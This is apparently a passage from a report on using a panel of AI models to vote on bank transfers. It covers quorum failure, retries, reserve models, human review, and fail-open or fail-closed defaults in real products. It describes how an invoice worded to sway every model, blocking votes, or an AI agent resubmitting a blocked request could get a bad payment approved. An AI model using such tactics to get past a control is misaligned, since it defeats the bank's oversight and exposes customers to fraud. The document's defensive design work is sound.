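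The bank can estimate f by listing who trained each model, who hosts it, who can change its instructions and where its access keys are stored, then counting how many models each of these could compromise. The largest count is the f to plan for. With a threshold of three, f must not exceed two, and the table for honest mistakes is a good reason to keep it at one. Ordinary security is often enough to keep f low, such as not storing all five access keys in the same place.

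An attacker who exploits a weakness shared by all the models can control every vote without compromising any model in advance. Kalai and colleagues expect consensus sampling to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, which are inputs that talk a model out of its safety training. An attacker has to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models, but some jailbreaks work on many models at once. For example, a criminal can write an invoice that all five of the bank's models read. If its wording sways all five, f is five for that payment and no threshold will stop the payment, though the separate check against the supplier's verified record still can.

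## What should the system do when the quorum fails?

When too few models answer, the bank's program has a transfer waiting and no decision from the panel. The program can try to get the missing votes, refer the decision to somebody outside the panel, or manage without a decision. The table lists the options in the order the program should consider them.

| Option | Sound when | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
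| Retry | The failure was technical and there is time left | Each new attempt is another chance to approve a bad transfer |
| Call reserve models | A provider is down and the reserves run elsewhere | The reserves fail for the same reason, or judge less well |
| Ask the user | The request is ambiguous | A deceived or dishonest user vouches for the payment |
| Pass the case to a person | Somebody qualified has time to look | The queue grows, or the reviewer approves without checking |
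| Act in part | The step is small and the bank can undo it alone | Small steps add up, or turn out to be permanent |
| Refuse | Waiting does little harm | The delay does harm of its own |

### Getting the missing votes

A retry should go only to the models that failed to answer. Running the whole panel again gives a bad transfer another chance to be approved. If each of the five models wrongly allows a bad transfer 10% of the time, independently of the other models and of its own earlier answers, at least three will allow it on 0.86% of runs. Over ten runs, the chance of at least one approval is 8.2%. An AI agent can easily trigger repeated runs by resubmitting a blocked request straight away, so the limit on attempts has to apply to the transfer, not to each request for it.

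The attempts also need an overall deadline. Kubernetes, open-source software that runs programs across many machines, can consult an outside service, called an admission webhook, before it accepts a change. It waits 10 seconds for a reply by default, and an administrator can choose any limit from 1 to 30 seconds, according to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* for version 1.35. A panel of models that read long invoices may need more time, but the bank should still set the total time limit in advance.

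Retrying the check must never repeat the payment. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* describes a webhook that adds a component without looking for an existing one, so a second run adds a duplicate. The bank can avoid this by giving each transfer a unique number and having the payment system ignore a second release with the same number.

If a provider is down for longer than the deadline, a reserve model can replace the missing one. This works only if the reserve doesn't fail too. Open Policy Agent's *Failing Closed*, part of the manual for a Kubernetes policy checker called Gatekeeper, warns that extra copies of the checker add little if they share a network switch, a power supply or a rack. Similarly, if the bank's reserve is hosted by the same cloud company as the missing model, a single outage could disable both.

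The program should call a reserve model only to replace a missing vote, never because a model voted "refuse". If it kept adding models until three had voted "allow", up to seven in total, the chance of paying a bad transfer would rise from 0.86% to 2.6%.

Reserves also weaken the protection against an attacker who stops models from voting. With five fixed members and a threshold of three "allow" votes, blocking a model's vote can't release a payment. But suppose one hostile model and one mistaken model vote "allow" on a forged invoice, and the attacker blocks the other three. If three reserves then vote and each is wrong 10% of the time, the chance that at least one supplies the third "allow" is 27%. The bank can reduce this risk by using reserves only when a provider has stopped answering any requests, not when several models fail on a single invoice.

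### Asking the user

More votes won't help if the request is unclear. Amazon's ambiguous result includes competing interpretations of a text, which a customer's software can use to ask a specific question. The bank's program might ask whether a payment is for the March or April invoice, then send the revised request to the whole panel.

It is unclear how well a program can recognise these cases. *Multi-Model Consensus*, a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, cites research in which debate among several models detected ambiguous queries with a 76.7% success rate. At that rate, the program would still ask a pointless question or fail to ask a useful one on many requests.

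A clarifying question should ask for a fact the models can check. "Is this supplier genuine?" is a poor question because somebody who believes a forged invoice will answer yes, as will a thief who has taken over the account. If an AI agent made the request, the question should go to the person it works for, since a forged invoice may have misled the agent too. One round of clarification is enough. After several, a dishonest user could learn which description of the payment gets it approved.

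### Passing the case to a person

The blog post also proposes using the level of agreement between models to decide when a person should review a case. When agreement is above 90% and each model reports high confidence, the system acts by itself. Between 70% and 90% it runs an extra check, and below 70% it passes the case to a person. With five valid votes, agreement can only be 100%, 80% or 60%, so each possible split falls into a different band. But if the only valid vote is a confident "allow", agreement is 100% and the system would act on that one vote, so this scheme needs a quorum too. The post gives no evidence for the thresholds and advises readers to calibrate their own.

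The number of votes required greatly affects the reviewers' workload. Suppose the bank handles 1,000 good transfers a day, a review takes six minutes, and the models err independently 10% of the time.

| Situation | Good transfers held per day | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Three "allow" votes needed | 9 | about 1 hour |
| Four needed | 81 | 8 hours |
| Five needed | 410 | 41 hours |
| Three needed, but only two models working | 1,000 | 100 hours |

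A review team that keeps up on ordinary days can't keep up during an outage that lasts all day. The bank therefore needs a rule for which payments to review first, such as those where a delay would do the most harm. It also needs a time limit, because a reviewer who has gone home for the weekend can leave a payment undecided, just as a missing vote can. If nobody answers in time, the program takes the default.

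Reviewers may also accept a machine's recommendation without checking it, which psychologists call automation bias. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of bad invoices when working alone, but half the time follows the machine's recommendation without looking further. The reviewer will then catch only 45% of the bad invoices marked "allow". According to the post, medical systems that send disputed cases to specialists get better outcomes, but it gives no figures, and the specialists' results would depend on how independently they judged.

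The bank can have reviewers record a verdict before they see the models' votes. They should still know why the case reached them, because "three models failed on this invoice" is useful evidence. The bank can measure how carefully reviewers check by adding known forgeries to the queue and counting how many they approve.

With some exceptions, Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires two people to verify an identification by a remote biometric system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. In this report's terms, this is a fixed threshold of two, which also serves as a quorum. If one person confirms the match and the other never replies, nobody may act on it.

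The requirement doesn't apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments published in July 2026 postponed the obligations for this class of high-risk system from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The new date is in Article 113 of the Act, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

A second reviewer, like a second model, adds little if they make the same mistakes as the first. The bank could require two people to review its largest payments, but it should keep each from seeing the other's verdict.

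### When acting is worth the risk

If nobody can supply a decision in time, the program has to choose between acting on what it has and doing nothing. Let B be the gain from carrying out a good transfer, C the loss from carrying out a bad one, and p the chance that this transfer is bad. Holding it counts as zero. The expected gain from paying is:

(1 − p)B − pC

This is above zero when:

p < B / (B + C)

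This is Chow's rule again, with gains and losses measured relative to holding the payment. If a bad payment costs 100 times what a good one gains, the highest acceptable chance of error is 1/101, or about 1%. A lone model with a 10% chance of being wrong is far above that limit, and so is a panel with a 3% shared error, which adding votes can't remove.

These comparisons treat the error rate as the chance that an approved transfer is bad. If a model errs equally often on good and bad transfers, the two are equal only when half the transfers it sees are bad. When bad transfers are rarer, an approved transfer is less likely to be bad than the error rate implies. The last column below uses the common-cause example with a threshold of three.

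| Bad transfers among those checked | Approval wrong, one model | Approval wrong, panel of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 10% | 3.3% |
| 1 in 10 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.11% | 0.03% |

With a limit of 1%, a lone model's "allow" is good enough if fewer than about 1 in 12 of these transfers are bad. The bank needs the share of bad transfers among those that failed the quorum, not its overall fraud rate, because votes are more likely to be missing on suspicious transfers. That share could be close to the overall rate during an ordinary outage and far above it when four models have declined to assess the same invoice.

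B also depends on what happens if the system doesn't pay now. If a person can release the payment tomorrow, paying now only avoids a day's delay. If avoiding that delay is worth £10 and a bad payment would lose £5,000, the limit is 10/5,010, or about 0.2%.

A reversible step lowers C, so it can be worth taking even when the risk of error is much higher. For example, the program could set the money aside instead of sending it, so that the payment can go out as soon as somebody approves it. If having the money ready saves £5 and setting it aside by mistake costs £10, the limit on the chance of error is 5/15, or 33%, so even a single "allow" with a 10% chance of being wrong is enough.

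The bank must be able to undo the step without the payee's help. Paying a fifth of the invoice doesn't qualify, since a thief would keep that fifth. Small payments also need a combined limit, because a thief can split a large sum into many of them. Approval to set money aside must not count as a vote to send it.

### What existing products do when a check fails

The bank's payment control fails closed, but some widely used AI safety tools fail open by default, letting a request continue when a check can't finish.

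Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, uses separate models to filter harmful prompts and answers. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* as of April 2026, a request still completes without filtering if the filter is down or can't finish in time. The reply has status code 200, the usual code for success. The only sign that filtering failed is an error entry with the code "content_filter_error", which Microsoft advises developers to check for.

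Microsoft's *Content filtering* had already described the same rule in October 2024. That page tells developers to look for the error in "content_filter_result", while the newer one uses "content_filter_results", so a program that follows the older instructions might look in the wrong place. Microsoft's June 2026 overview of guardrails in Foundry, its platform for models and agents, doesn't explain what happens when a guardrail fails to run, so developers would have to test that themselves.

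OpenAI's Guardrails library, which adds safety checks to other developers' applications, also fails open by default. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, as of February 2026, if a check fails to run, the library reports "tripwire_triggered=False" and continues. A check that finds no problem gives the same result. OpenAI gives an invalid model name as an example, so misspelling the model's name in the settings could disable a check while the application carries on normally.

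OpenAI calls this default "Fail-Safe Mode". In engineering, a fail-safe system moves to its safe state when something breaks, so the name could mislead a bank that relies on the check. The alternative, "Fail-Secure Mode", raises an error when a check can't run, but developers have to switch it on. According to OpenAI, the TypeScript version also defaults to Fail-Safe Mode. OpenAI's reference pages show that the result object in the Python version has a separate field, "execution_failed", so a developer who reads it can tell a failed check from a clean result.

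Kubernetes, by contrast, rejects a request if an admission webhook returns an error or times out, unless an administrator has changed the failure policy from "Fail" to "Ignore". The default is the same in the version 1.35 reference and the more recent good-practice guide. The drawback, according to the guide, is that Kubernetes may reject acceptable requests while a webhook is down.

Adding a component can reverse that default. Gatekeeper sets the policy to "Ignore", at least in the documentation for version 3.17, and relies on a later audit to find anything that got past it.

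| Product | Default when the check fails | Documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI content filter | Open: the request completes unfiltered | April 2026 |
| OpenAI Guardrails library | Open: the result shows no violation | February 2026 |
| Kubernetes admission webhooks | Closed: Kubernetes rejects the request | Version 1.35 |
| Gatekeeper | Open: a later audit looks for violations | Version 3.17 |

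Failing open is defensible for a chatbot. Most conversations are harmless, an unfiltered reply seldom does much damage, and a service that stopped whenever its filter was slow would annoy its users. A later audit can also work well for computer settings, which an administrator can correct, but it would find a fraudulent payment too late.

The Kubernetes guide recommends that webhooks that modify requests fail open, with a separate check afterwards that the final request complies with policy. A bank could similarly let a transfer continue if the model that fills in missing invoice details is unavailable, as long as the final vote fails closed.

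The bank should test its defaults by causing faults on purpose. It can disconnect each model, enter a wrong model name and stop the counting program, then see whether a test payment goes through. Houtermans recommends the same kind of fault injection for industrial safety systems, and warns that acceptance tests often barely cover what happens after a fault.

### When refusing does harm

Refusing is a good default for most bank transfers because the bank can usually send a wrongly blocked payment the next day, but it may never recover a stolen one. With this default, the program also doesn't have to estimate p, which is especially hard when most of the panel is missing.

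In other settings, stopping can be expensive even when it works as intended. Reliabilityweb describes a gas turbine that shut down without an emergency. It had three safety controllers, R, S and T, and a two-out-of-three vote that should have tolerated the loss of one. Controller R began to miss its timing and fell out of step with S and T. The system classed this as a dangerous fault, and R disabled its outputs, as designed. This forced the safety channels to their safe values and shut the turbine down.

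The article defends the shutdown on the grounds that voting protects against a single failure only while the controllers remain synchronised. It gives no figure for what the shutdown cost the plant. It also notes that R had been producing alarms beforehand, and that a prompt response might have prevented the shutdown. A bank could similarly treat a rise in timeouts as a warning to act before the quorum fails.

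A failed check can also cause damage beyond the request it was meant to examine. Egan's *How a simple admission webhook lead to a cluster outage* describes an upgrade to a group of machines shared by many development teams. A policy webhook stopped responding, so a routine update timed out and the upgrade stalled. The machines could no longer report that they were healthy, and an automatic repair system began to destroy and recreate them in an endless loop. Every team lost service. The engineers recovered by deleting the webhook, and later limited it to the kinds of change its policy covered.

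A check that fails closed can even prevent its own repair. Open Policy Agent gives the example of a system that has lost all its machines. It can't add a new machine until Gatekeeper approves the request, and Gatekeeper can't run without a machine. The bank would be in the same position if its panel had to approve the overdue bill from the company that hosts the models.

Refusing can also be more dangerous than allowing because of how the request is worded. Suppose a customer reports a stolen card and the AI agent asks to freeze it. If the panel fails and the program refuses, the thief can keep spending. Freezing the card is easy to reverse, so the fail-safe default here is to allow it. The bank has to set the default for each kind of action by asking what happens if the program does nothing.

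The bank can account for this harm by adding it to B. If a blocked payment would delay an urgent delivery of medicine, B might be as large as C, which raises the limit from 1% to 50%. But a criminal can invent an emergency, so the bank should decide in advance which payees and payments count as urgent, and not rely on the wording of the request.

A few named people need a way to override the program in cases nobody foresaw. The Kubernetes reference has an example called "breakglass", in which authorised users can skip a webhook that otherwise fails closed. The override can't require the panel's approval, because it has to work when the panel doesn't. It should cover one payment at a time and leave a record, because an attacker who can force the panel to abstain may be hoping staff will start using the override routinely.

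### What to tell the user and the log

A blocked transfer can mean that too few models answered, that they disagreed, or that they assessed the payment and rejected it. The bank needs a separate outcome for each. With a threshold of three votes for either answer, they look like this:

| Outcome | Example (allow–refuse–missing) | What to tell the user | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quorum | 2–0–3 | "We couldn't complete our checks. Your payment is on hold." | Retry, use reserves, then review |
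| Disagreement | 2–2–1 | "Your payment needs a closer look." | Clarify or review |
| Refused on the merits | 1–3–1 | "We declined this payment", with the reason and a way to appeal | Stop, unless the user appeals |

The program should use the quorum in this table only to choose the label. If it also used the quorum to decide whether to pay, it could bring back the no-show paradox.

Kubernetes separates these cases in its counts of rejected requests. It labels a rejection "calling_webhook_error" when it happened because the webhook failed, and "no_error" when the webhook worked and rejected the request. The request is blocked either way, but an administrator can see whether to repair the webhook or change the request.

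The emergency signals in the turbine's logs came from R's own shutdown, so the investigators had to rule out real emergencies before they could trace the fault to R. Similarly, if the bank logged every missing vote as "refuse", its fraud team could spend a day investigating suppliers when the real problem was an outage.

Users should know whether to wait, explain or appeal, but they don't need the tally, and a thief who learned that a forged invoice was one vote short could adjust it and try again. Staff need the full record, including which models failed and how, every retry and reserve, and the name of anyone who released the payment. The record should also show whether that person saw the models' votes before deciding, so the bank can check whether reviewers who saw them approved more bad payments.
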